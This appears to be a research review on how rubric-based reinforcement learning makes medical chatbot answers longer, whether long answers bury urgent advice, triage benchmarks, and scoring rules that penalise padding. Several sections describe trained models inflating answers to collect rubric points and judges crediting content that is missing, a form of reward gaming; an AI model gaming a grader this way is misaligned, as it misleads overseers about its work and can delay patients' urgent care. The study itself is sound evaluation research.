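A developer could reward a chatbot for what the reader learns instead of for what the answer contains. Jang and colleagues tried this with NoteAid-Chatbot, a 3-billion-parameter model that explains hospital discharge notes to patients. They first trained it to imitate artificial conversations based on 8,000 invented notes, then used reinforcement learning on another 2,000. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot discussed each note with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice test, and its score determined the chatbot's reward.

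The chatbot's messages got shorter as training went on, while the simulated patient's test scores rose. The researchers suggest that unnecessary information made the simulated patient more likely to answer wrongly, so padding lowered the chatbot's reward, whereas additive scoring usually doesn't penalize it. The reading grade also fell, from 10.8 for the original model to 7.2, but the imitation stage had already brought it down to 7.6, so the comprehension reward explains more of the brevity than of the plainer wording.

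Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones, though. In the Oxford study, simulated users did better than people, and their results barely predicted how well people did on each scenario. A chatbot trained this way might learn what helps GPT-4o-mini pass a test, which may not help a worried patient with little schooling.

The test on people was very small, with 13 students playing patients. They spent 15 minutes learning about a real discharge note through a chat window, without seeing the note, and then took a comprehension test.

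| Who explained the note | Students taught | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Students without expertise | 5 | 0.650 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 0.719 |
| An expert | 4 | 0.750 |

Each test had five to ten questions, so the chatbot's lead over the non-experts is less than one question per student. Jang and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance because the groups were so small. The students also averaged over 33 out of 36 on a health literacy test, so the result is weak evidence about the patients who need the most help. Nobody tried a wordier version of the chatbot on people, so the experiment can't show that its shorter messages helped the students learn.

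### Why people often prefer the longer answer

There is much more evidence that people like long answers than that they misunderstand them. In a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions from a public forum as more empathic than physicians' replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, reports that ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The review finds that patients often appreciate thorough explanations, although long ones can overwhelm some patients.

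Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 1,454 members of the public and 65 of the same questions. The chatbot's replies scored 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. People preferred the chatbot's replies even when they believed a chatbot had written them. Trained raters who didn't know who had written each reply found the physicians' replies less reassuring and much more rushed. Readers can take a short reply as a sign that the doctor didn't care enough to write more.

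Other studies have found similar results. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), patients felt 0.43 points more cared for on a five-point scale when they read AI drafts than when they read human replies. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer responses get higher ratings for compassion and recommends thorough answers for that reason.

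But chatbots and physicians differ in more than length, including tone, structure and how much advice they give. Comparing replies from the same kind of author avoids part of this problem. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024) found that clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, got higher satisfaction ratings when they were longer. Length had no clear effect among AI replies, which averaged 1,471 characters. Perhaps people dislike replies that are too short but stop caring about length once a reply is reasonably full. The evidence for this is weak, because chance could explain the difference between the estimated effects (0.23 for clinicians and 0.10 for AI).

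*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), a German study, asked the most direct question about length. It showed 224 people two replies to the same question from a health forum. A physiotherapist wrote about 55 words of general advice, and ChatGPT wrote about 290 words with headings and specific exercises. Most participants (86.6%) found the longer reply's length more appropriate. However, the study used only one question, and everyone saw the physiotherapist's reply first. Almost half of the participants had a university degree. Participants may also have been rating the exercises, which the short reply didn't include.

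These comparisons mostly set a very short human reply against a chatbot reply of 200 to 300 words. They are good evidence that 50 words can be too few. They don't show that people would prefer answers several times longer, like those the rubric-trained models wrote.

### Whether people understand the answers they prefer

A reader may like an answer because it seems thorough and kind, yet miss its main point. None of these preference studies tested for this. Schulz and colleagues asked readers whether they would know what to do next, and 63.4% rated the longer reply higher, but the study didn't check whether those readers could name the right next step. The Oxford study checked what people learned but didn't ask them to choose between long and short answers.

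*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) provides clearer evidence that people can prefer bad advice. The researchers showed 100 adults in Bangalore nearly identical chatbot conversations that ended in different treatments. Most preferred the chatbot that went against medical guidelines, for example by recommending antibiotics for a common cold. Antibiotics are widely overused in India, so many participants expected them. The researchers then showed another 100 people the sound advice with a sentence or two added to explain that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. Preferences shifted toward the sound advice, so the explanation was probably worth the extra length.

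That experiment concerns the treatment rather than the length, and it didn't test understanding. A direct test would randomly give people a short or a long version of a chatbot answer, both with the same essential advice. Participants would rate the answer and then, with the text still on the screen, say what they would do and why. The test should especially include people with limited health literacy, who were little represented in the studies that favor longer replies.

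## Whether urgent advice still stands out in a long answer

Urgent advice helps only if the patient notices it, sees that it applies to them and acts on it before anything else in the answer. How easily a reader can do this is the advice's salience. Four questions give a workable way to judge it:

- How many words does the patient read before reaching the advice?
- How many other instructions compete with it?
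- Does it apply now, or only if some condition holds?
- Does anything else in the answer point the other way?

Longer answers have more opportunities to fail on each of these, but a short answer can fail on all four. Rubrics usually test for none of them. For example, an answer earns the same points for "Tells the user to seek emergency care" whether that advice is in the first line or the fourteenth bullet.

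### Two answers about chest pain with the same score

In this invented example, a man of 58 writes that his chest has felt tight since breakfast, that the tightness goes into his left arm and that he is sweating. Here is one answer:

> Chest tightness has many causes, including acid reflux, a strained muscle, anxiety and heart problems. An antacid often eases reflux, and rest helps a strained muscle. Write down when the pain started and what makes it worse. Smoking and high blood pressure both raise the risk of heart disease. Tightness that spreads to the arm, with sweating, can be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now. Do not drive yourself to hospital.

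The second answer has the same sentences in a different order, plus one that tells him when the rest applies:

> Call an ambulance now. Do not drive yourself to hospital. Tightness that spreads to the arm, with sweating, can be a heart attack.
>
> The rest can wait until a doctor has checked your heart. Chest tightness has many causes, including acid reflux, a strained muscle, anxiety and heart problems. An antacid often eases reflux, and rest helps a strained muscle. Write down when the pain started and what makes it worse. Smoking and high blood pressure both raise the risk of heart disease.

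| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Met | Met |
| Explains that this can be a heart attack | +6 | Met | Met |
| Warns against driving | +4 | Met | Met |
| Names other possible causes | +4 | Met | Met |
| Asks about past heart problems | +4 | Unmet | Unmet |
| Mentions antacids for reflux | +3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions risk factors for heart disease | +3 | Met | Met |
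| Suggests noting when the pain started | +2 | Met | Met |

Both answers earn 32 of 36 points (0.89). In the first, the man reads 62 words before the instruction to call an ambulance, including a suggestion that an antacid or some rest might help. If he has antacids, he may try one and wait. The second answer also mentions antacids, but only as something for later. It is 11 words longer than the first, so urgent advice can be made to stand out without shortening the answer.

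In a 72-word answer, the wrong order delays him by about 20 seconds. If the instruction came equally late in a 960-word answer, the average length after training with the strong judge, he would read for about four minutes before reaching it. The judge model always receives the whole text, so the delay doesn't affect its scores.

This rubric does reward the extra material, since an answer with only the three urgent sentences would score 0.56. Asking about past heart problems would bring either long answer up to full marks, although the question could delay the man. The scoring guide in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that deal with patients, makes an exception for clear danger signs such as chest pain, where the correct response is to send the patient for emergency care at once, without extensive questions.

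### What CARE-Bench found

Many cases are less clear than this one, and the right first step may be to ask a question. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) test whether a chatbot communicates the right action for what the patient has revealed so far. They used GPT-5.5 and human reviewers to rebuild 500 cases from medical dialogues, online consultations and clinicians' follow-up questions. Each case reveals the patient's information in one to three stages, and each stage has one correct action out of four.

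Eleven models answered 269 stages that the researchers had held back for testing. The models received only the patient's words in the first round, and in the other they also received a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 read each answer and recorded which action the answer communicated. The table shows how often, on average, the models communicated the correct action.

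| Correct action | Patient's words only | With the short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Nonurgent professional care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models did best on urgent cases. When they missed one, they mostly recommended nonurgent care, so the patient would learn that a doctor should look at the problem but not how soon. They did worst when they needed to ask a question first, and usually recommended a nonurgent visit instead.

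Hua and colleagues use ChatGPT's answer to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" as an example of the problem. The answer begins with self-care advice to sit or lie down, sip water and eat something light. The instruction to call 911 comes next, and applies if the dizziness is new or severe or comes with any of 12 other symptoms. The answer then repeats many of these symptoms, citing two health organizations, and lists common harmless causes. Questions about whether the room is spinning, whether the user has eaten and whether they can walk steadily come only at the end.

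Hua and colleagues count three types of action signal here: self-care advice, conditional urgent care and a request for information. They think the request should have been the main action, with brief safety precautions. The answer is only about 195 words long, but the questions start after about 165. The condition for urgent care is also hard to apply. Someone who has just started to feel dizzy has new dizziness, so a literal reader would call 911 before reaching the questions.

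Mixed answers are difficult to classify even for careful readers, and a dizzy patient is unlikely to find them easier. Two reviewers checked GPT-5.5's classifications of 120 answers, and after a strict review one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The difficult cases included answers that combined questions, low-risk advice and a conditional suggestion to see a clinician.

The test also limited answers to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. This may have affected 14.3% of the answers written without the short instruction and 4.0% of those written with it. Hua and colleagues warn that the limit could penalize wordy models that give their recommendation late. Those models' scores are therefore less certain, but a patient who stops reading after a minute would also miss a recommendation that came after the cutoff.

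Models often fail to choose to ask a question at all, so burying it in a long answer is only part of the problem. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the public CARE-Bench cases and asked them to assign a probability to each of the four actions, without writing any prose. The models recognized between 0 and 10 of the 37 stages that called for a question. One of them, a decision model called Jev, recognized 36 when the researchers asked separately whether it had enough information. But it also flagged missing information in over half of the 98 stages where the patient had already said enough. A chatbot tuned this way would ask many needless questions.

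### The ChatGPT Health study and the reply to it

The best-known test of urgent advice from a consumer chatbot examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published the study in *Nature Medicine* the following month. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians set the correct level of urgency for 60 written cases. The researchers then ran each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, for a total of 960 answers.

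Hua and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies, advising less urgent care than the case needed. It also over-triaged 64.8% of nonurgent cases that patients could manage at home. According to Mount Sinai, it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. This answer fails the fourth question about salience because the recommendation contradicts the warning. Length can't be the reason, since the prompt limited the explanation to 150 words.

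OpenAI said the study doesn't reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors. The prompt required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this format matters. They gave the same 60 cases to six leading models, but not to ChatGPT Health, and changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer or both. The last column covers only the four cases behind the 51.6% figure.

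| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the measured failure rate on emergencies. However, the emergency figures come from very few cases. The original 51.6% failure rate is 33 out of 64 answers, all about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The clinician who checked answers for the reply also doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

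The prose answers for the patient with possible ketoacidosis typically included advice to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two judge models had to assign each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring its advice about what to do if things changed. When they marked one of these emergencies as under-triaged, they always chose C, meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. C leaves out both the advice to be seen today and the advice about when to go to the emergency department.

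Such answers are common. In a keyword search of the 720 prose answers to the patient-style messages, 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a one-turn test marks these answers as final, although they are the start of a conversation.

This is a good reason not to read 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots fail people in emergencies, but it doesn't show that prose answers are safe. The models wrote new answers in each format, so their recommendations may have changed along with their marks, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also withdrew their earlier, broader claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage. Their clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but a clinician can work out a conditional plan much more easily than a frightened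 patient can.

### When the patient has to settle the condition alone

Conditional advice is often right. You et al. looked at 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency referral on which a majority of physicians had agreed. In 180 of them, the need for emergency care depended on something the user hadn't said. Under HealthBench's guidance for these cases, a response can either ask about the missing facts or outline what to do in each situation. A model with only one turn can therefore earn the points by listing the situations and leaving the patient to choose among them.

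To follow the ketoacidosis advice, a patient has to notice the condition, take a reading, compare it with the threshold and then seek care. If nine in ten patients managed each step (an invented figure), only about two in three would complete all four. The words "or if you can't check" help a great deal because they tell patients without a meter what to do. Such a default takes only a few words, but an ordinary criterion for conditional advice gives no extra points for it.

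Patients can tell whether 48 hours have passed more easily than whether dizziness is "severe". Deciding severity takes judgment, and patients may use a chatbot because they don't trust their own judgment. In *Use of ChatGPT for Urinary Symptom Management*, a study of 30 people with spinal cord injury or disease, participants often found advice such as monitoring symptoms for 48 hours before seeking care clear and practical. However, some found "seek medical advice if symptoms persist beyond 72 hours" too general for someone with their medical history.

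Making advice conditional can also obscure it. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a related study of smaller models, a clinician read 16 answers. In one asthma case, two judge models classified the hedged answer as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician thought it put off the decision, when the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation. This is only one answer, but it shows that readers can disagree about whether a hedged answer recommends anything.

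The Oxford study suggests that patients miss some of the good advice in chatbot answers. Given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases and tended to underestimate the urgency. Bean and colleagues note that the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, which people struggled with. Many users also left out important symptoms, which contributed to the gap.

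### Whether minor items weaken major ones

Even if the patient reads every word, minor items may make the major ones seem less serious. The clearest evidence comes from research on US television commercials for prescription drugs, which list serious side effects, such as stroke, alongside minor ones, such as dry mouth. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested how the minor ones affect people's judgment in six experiments with 3,059 Americans.

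In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78-second version, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that named three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall. The result was the same for printed advertisements and for a one-page table of benefits and harms.

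The researchers' explanation is that readers average the severity of side effects instead of adding it up. Suppose a reader rates two serious side effects 9 out of 10 each and two minor ones 2 each. Including the minor ones raises the total from 18 to 22 but lowers the average from 9 to 5.5. The longer list therefore scores higher under additive scoring, but a reader who averages finds it less worrying. If people judge the urgency of a chatbot's answer in the same way, each minor tip could raise the answer's score while making its warning seem less urgent.

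People who heard the full commercial remembered slightly more of the serious side effects (3.18 against 2.78) and still rated the drug as less dangerous, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the lower rating. A test of whether patients recall the urgent advice could therefore miss the effect.

The effect is small, though, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation when pooled across the experiments. With an effect this size, there is about a 58% chance that a random person who saw only the serious side effects would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the full list, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In several of the experiments, the full list also had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. Rating a list of side effects is different from deciding whether to call an ambulance, so the studies make dilution plausible in medical answers but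 don't show that it changes what patients do.

The dilution disappeared when the researchers printed the serious side effects in larger, bold red type, even though the minor ones were still listed. Emphasis might also keep one urgent sentence in a chatbot's answer from being diluted, provided the answer doesn't put a dozen headings in bold too. Order made no clear difference in a separate test with 200 people, whose ratings were almost the same whether the minor side effects came before the serious ones (5.62) or after them (5.72).

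The order of the two chest-pain answers still matters despite that result. Sivanathan and Kakkar used a short list that people could read to the end, and they measured how serious it seemed. In a long answer, order also determines what patients have read by the time they stop, and what they might try first. Later work on dilution is further from medicine. *When Less is More* tests whether adding a weak argument to a strong one makes people less persuaded, in areas such as legal reasoning and AI regulation. According to its subtitle, bad arguments can weaken good ones.

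### What shortening an answer can remove

Shortening an answer carries the opposite risk of removing urgent advice. Many answers need safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should make them seek care, and how fast. Most readers won't need the warning, so it can look like padding. An editor who keeps only what applies now would delete it, but someone with mild dizziness in the morning may develop weakness on one side in the afternoon, after the conversation is over, and need it then.

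In CARE-Bench, 5 of the 11 models missed more urgent cases with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented than without it. Gemini Flash Lite's misses rose from 3 to 10 of the 51 urgent stages (5.9% to 19.6%). The other six models missed fewer, and the average improved slightly. Because the instruction asked for more than brevity, it is unclear how much of either change came from shorter answers.

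The benchmark also can't show whether the warnings disappeared. Its scoring rules count advice about what to do if a symptom appears only when the patient already has that symptom, so an answer that recommends self-care gets the same label with or without such warnings. GPT-6 Sol's score on HealthBench Consensus is more reassuring because it held up when the answers became 44% shorter, but that score is an average over many kinds of criteria. To find out which warnings shortening removes, physicians would have to list the ones each case needs and check for them in both the longer and shorter answers.

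An answer usually has room for a few instructions. In *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*, patients received at most four instructions and could repeat all of them as they left the doctor's office, although they forgot some later. A chatbot could give one immediate action and two or three warning signs, and leave causes and prevention tips for a follow-up question. The dizziness answer's 12 symptoms are harder to justify, because a reader has to check each one before knowing whether to call 911.

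Hiding text behind a button is a riskier way to shorten an answer. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), some people didn't realize at first that they could expand a collapsed answer, and everyone preferred to see it in full. A developer who puts details behind a button should keep the warning signs visible.

### The search for a direct test of length

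No published experiment appears to have given patients the same urgent advice in a short and a long answer and recorded what they did. The claim that long answers delay urgent care is therefore an inference from the evidence above.

The closest study is by Sayres and colleagues at Google, who let people discuss their own health questions with chatbots that asked for more details. In the first round of interviews, at least 9 of the 10 participants answered one or more of the chatbot's questions. In the second round, where answers were longer and the questions sometimes appeared in the middle, only 1 of 10 answered any directly. Participants said they hadn't always noticed the questions or thought them essential, and they were more likely to scan the answers than to read them through. Yet they tended to say they valued the longer answers.

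This pattern is consistent with a salience problem, but the groups were tiny, the chatbots differed in other ways, and replying to a question is much easier than going to hospital. As a remedy, the researchers mainly changed where text appeared, training the chatbot to put its questions in a consistent place and moving the full answer into a separate column. In a later study with 130 people, users of this version often answered its questions, even though the full answer was still on the screen.

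Other studies measure decisions or care but don't vary length. In a randomized trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently various cases needed care before and after using a tool. With a symptom-checking app, their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, while with ChatGPT it stayed at about 54%. ChatGPT users recognized more emergencies afterward (90.9%, up from 68.2%), but there were so few emergency cases that chance could explain the rise. They also became worse at recognizing cases suited to self-care. Some of them evidently noticed urgent advice and accepted it, perhaps too often.

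*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, found in clinic records that patients with access to a chatbot before their visit received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests, in line with the chatbot's cautious advice about medication. So a chatbot's advice can affect the care patients receive, and researchers can measure the effect. Such evidence is still rare. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* finds, in its section on symptom assessment, that studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice or seek care relied largely on what participants said they would do.

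An experiment on urgent advice should vary the position of the advice as well as the length of the answer. Researchers could write four answers to the same message, short or long, with the urgent instruction first or last, and ask people what they would do in the next ten minutes. If the long answer worked as well as the short one when the instruction came first, developers could put the instruction first and keep the detail. If the long answer still did worse, the extra text itself would be part of the problem.

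## Communication-quality criteria and scoring rules that make extra content cost points

Developers can reduce the reward for padding by adding criteria about how an answer reads or by changing the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a score. Researchers have tried both when training medical chatbots. In the studies that measured length, answers got somewhat shorter but usually stayed very long.

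### What communication-quality criteria ask for

Communication-quality criteria cover features such as plain wording, clear structure and a suitable level of detail, and only some of them favor short answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a rubric for someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. An answer fails the rubric's communication requirement if it uses unexplained jargon or ends without a summary of the key safety message. Explaining terms and adding a summary both take words, so a model can meet this requirement by writing more.

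Criteria that favor brevity carry far fewer points than criteria for content. All style and communication items together hold only about a tenth of the points in HealthBench and in the training rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. In the calf-pain rubric, the long answer loses 3 points for failing to use plain language but gains 4 for describing the ultrasound scan. The short answer would score higher only if plain language were worth more than 21 points, over twice as much as the advice to be seen that day.

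GRPO can weaken a brevity criterion further. Once the model writes so much that all sixteen answers to a question fail the criterion, the shortest answer no longer gains any advantage from it.

### A heavier criterion, and how judges apply it

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a much more heavily weighted criterion to every rubric. The criterion was whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total points. After training with the additive reward, appropriateness was 34.2 with the criterion and 26.0 without it, but the average answer shrank only from 11,700 to 10,600 characters. The gain in appropriateness is also less impressive than it looks, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness.

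The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to see what made the training judge fail them on this criterion.

| Version of the answer | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Reworded without changing the content | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation added | 80.5% |
| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7% |

The judge's verdicts changed when content was added but barely changed when the most important sentence was removed. The judge was also too strict. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of its failing verdicts and found 52.0% of those on the original answers unwarranted, and 67.3% of those on answers with only extra detail. A criterion like this can therefore discourage useful detail along with padding.

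Judges seem better at assessing some aspects of communication than others. On HealthBench's communication theme, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.63 against 0.62). Its weakest theme was level of detail, where physicians also agreed least, and the lack of a clear standard from physicians limits how much a better judge can help.

A judge may also prefer an answer even when it recognizes that the answer is repetitive. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole science answers, it chose the rubric-trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. When it separately checked the winning answers for unhelpful or repeated material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. A separate concision criterion lets the judge record this problem, but the scoring rule determines how much it affects the score.

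### Subtracting points for wrong content

*ConRub-Med* uses three-state scoring. The judge labels the content for each criterion correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the score is the average. Under ordinary marking, a false statement about a criterion earns zero, the same as saying nothing, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

Suppose an answer about calf pain claims that a positive result on the blood test proves there is a clot, which is false because other conditions can also cause a positive result. Ordinary marking gives this claim zero points, the same as leaving the explanation out, while three-state scoring deducts a point. A sentence with a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of being wrong therefore raises the expected score by 0.4 points under ordinary marking but lowers it by 0.2 under three-state scoring.

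Three-state scoring also avoids a weakness of a single "contains a false claim" item, which an answer can fail only once. Each criterion the answer gets wrong lowers the score, and the rubric's author doesn't have to predict the mistakes. But correct padding still loses no points, and an error outside the listed topics can affect only the general items on accuracy and appropriateness that every rubric includes. Correct items can also still offset wrong ones. An answer with two correct items and one wrong one scores a third, the same as an answer with one correct item and two missing.

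The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same questions and criteria using three methods. The third method adds a tie-breaker, in which a judge compares the eight answers to a question in pairs if they all receive the same reward.

| Training | Length late in training (tokens) | HealthBench Hard | Medical average | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 5,223 | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
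| Three-state scoring | 4,738 | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| Three-state scoring with tie-breaker | 4,481 | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

Three-state scoring shortened answers by 9%, and the full method by 14%. Even the shortest average is around 3,400 English words, about 17 minutes of reading. The tie-breaker's effect on length may be partly chance, because the judge chose the longer answer in exactly half of the 120 comparisons that counted. Each result also comes from a single training run.

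*ConRub-Med* reports that models trained with ordinary marking reached higher training rewards than those trained with three-state scoring (0.780 to 0.802, against 0.751 to 0.753) but had a lower medical average. It suggests that they earned points by mentioning more things, some of them unsupported. The rewards are weak evidence for this, because three-state scoring subtracts points for errors and would give many of the same answers a lower reward. The medical average is better evidence, but half of three-state scoring's 2.25-point gain comes from PubMedQA, a test about research abstracts. Training lowered the score on that test from 76.4 to 64.8 with ordinary marking and to 71.6 with three-state scoring.

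Instruction-following scores also matter for length because a patient may ask for a brief answer. The untrained model scored 87.3. The tie-breaker prevented most of the large drop from that score, while three-state scoring prevented none of it.

### Checking that credited content is present

Penalties for wrong content don't help when the judge gives points for content that is missing, as it did for the patient with a stent. MetaRubric, the training method that Fan and Yoon propose, has the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1:

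- Satisfaction: does the answer fulfill the requirement?
- Coverage: does it contain the required information or action?
- Support: do the answer and the permitted evidence back this up?

The score for a criterion is the lowest of its component scores, including coverage and satisfaction. For example, if the criterion is to ask where a patient with a stent lives, a reply that never asks should get 0 for coverage. It then gets 0 for the criterion, even if the judge mistakenly gives it full marks for satisfaction. This still depends on the judge noticing the omission when asked about it directly.

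MetaRubric also reduces the reward for padding. A quality score, Q, is the lowest of the answer's ratings for relevance, coherence and concision, and the reward from the rubric is:

reward = (rubric score, capped by how well the whole answer is supported) × (1 + Q) ÷ 2

An answer with a concision rating of 0 therefore loses at least half of its rubric reward, but it may still outscore a short answer. If the long calf-pain answer is fully supported and has a Q of 0.5, its score falls from 0.84 to 0.63, still above the short answer's 0.44. Even with a perfect Q, the short answer would score higher only if the long one's Q were below about 0.05.

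Another part of the reward may favor longer answers. A small language model uses the answer to complete a multiple-choice test on facts the answer should contain. This checks that the information is there, but including more facts can help the model get more questions right, and the test doesn't penalize extra text.

With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, and ordinary GRPO scored 10.6. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't change the rubric, scored slightly higher than MetaRubric at 13.3. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points, so the checks probably help, although each result comes from one training run. Fan and Yoon don't report answer lengths, and every version they compared kept the concision factor, so its effect is unknown. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens during HealthBench training, which left little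 room for the growth in length seen elsewhere.

### Groups of criteria that count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that makes it harder to collect easy points one at a time. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause that names a disqualifying error, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group, and the answer earns that group's points only if it meets every requirement and avoids the error.

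This makes isolated items less valuable and completing a nearly finished group more valuable. Suppose a group holds 30% of the points and has three equally important criteria, each of which the model meets half the time. Raising the chance of meeting one criterion from 50% to 60% adds 0.0075 to the expected score (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), assuming the chances are independent. If the model already meets the other two 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.024. Under additive scoring, it adds 0.010 in both cases.

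However, the points for each group are still added together. The rubric for the car accident combines 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three scores 0.75. The groups also require a lot of content. To pass the one on causes, an answer has to cover minor and life-threatening injuries and explain how one problem could cause pain in both places.

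The table shows how versions of this method affected a 4-billion-parameter model. The drift limit is a penalty for moving away from the original model, set to the middle of the three strengths tested.

| Training | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive reward | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
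| ProRubric without failure clauses | 10,600 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 11,500 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with the heavy appropriateness criterion | 9,200 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| Additive reward with drift limit | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| ProRubric with drift limit | 4,900 | 30.5 | 48.0 |

ProRubric alone made answers 16% shorter than the additive reward did, but they were still more than three times their original length. For "My baby has a fever", the answer shrank from 10,890 to 5,277 characters and now met both of the physicians' criteria.

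Combining ProRubric with the drift limit gave the most promising result for length. The limit halved the length of answers under ProRubric but did not shorten them under the additive reward. The model kept much of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. Additive scoring may reward each extra item enough to outweigh a moderate limit, while ProRubric's grouping weakens that incentive. The result held across three training runs, but all were in one family of models.

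The editing test helps explain why ProRubric's answers stay long without the limit. Naming an item without analyzing it raises the reward by only 2.2 points, compared with 7.3 under the additive reward, and recommending a needless high-risk test now lowers it by 5.8 points. But when the researchers added a substantial passage to the end of an answer to each of 35 medical questions, ProRubric's reward rose by 48.8 points, more than the additive reward's 41.4. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group, so the deletion could not lower their scores further.

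Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the medical comparisons with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 80%.

### Training on one quality at a time

Lan and colleagues divide HealthBench's criteria by its five axes and train on one axis at a time, so different kinds of criteria aren't added together. They switch axes after each pass through the data, and their default order is completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. While the model trains on communication quality, extra facts can't make up for unclear writing. If plain language were the only communication criterion for the calf-pain question, the short answer would score 1 at this stage and the long one 0.

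Communication criteria don't limit the answer at the completeness stage, so the final length depends on the order of the stages and how much the model retains from each.

Alternating raised the HealthBench score at all four model sizes, for example from 0.690 to 0.716 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the 14-billion one. The same judge produced these scores and the training reward, so the scores may partly reflect its mistakes. Lan and colleagues don't report answer lengths or show whether communication improved. Their 2,048-token limit would have stopped answers from growing as long as ProRubric's sometimes did.

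The order of the stages affects the result. A version that tried each axis on 30% of the data before choosing the next one scored 0.746, compared with 0.712 for fixed orders. It used every axis equally often, so the improvement came from the order alone. A developer could use the same search to find an order that keeps answers short, but would have to include length or concision in the score used to choose the next stage.

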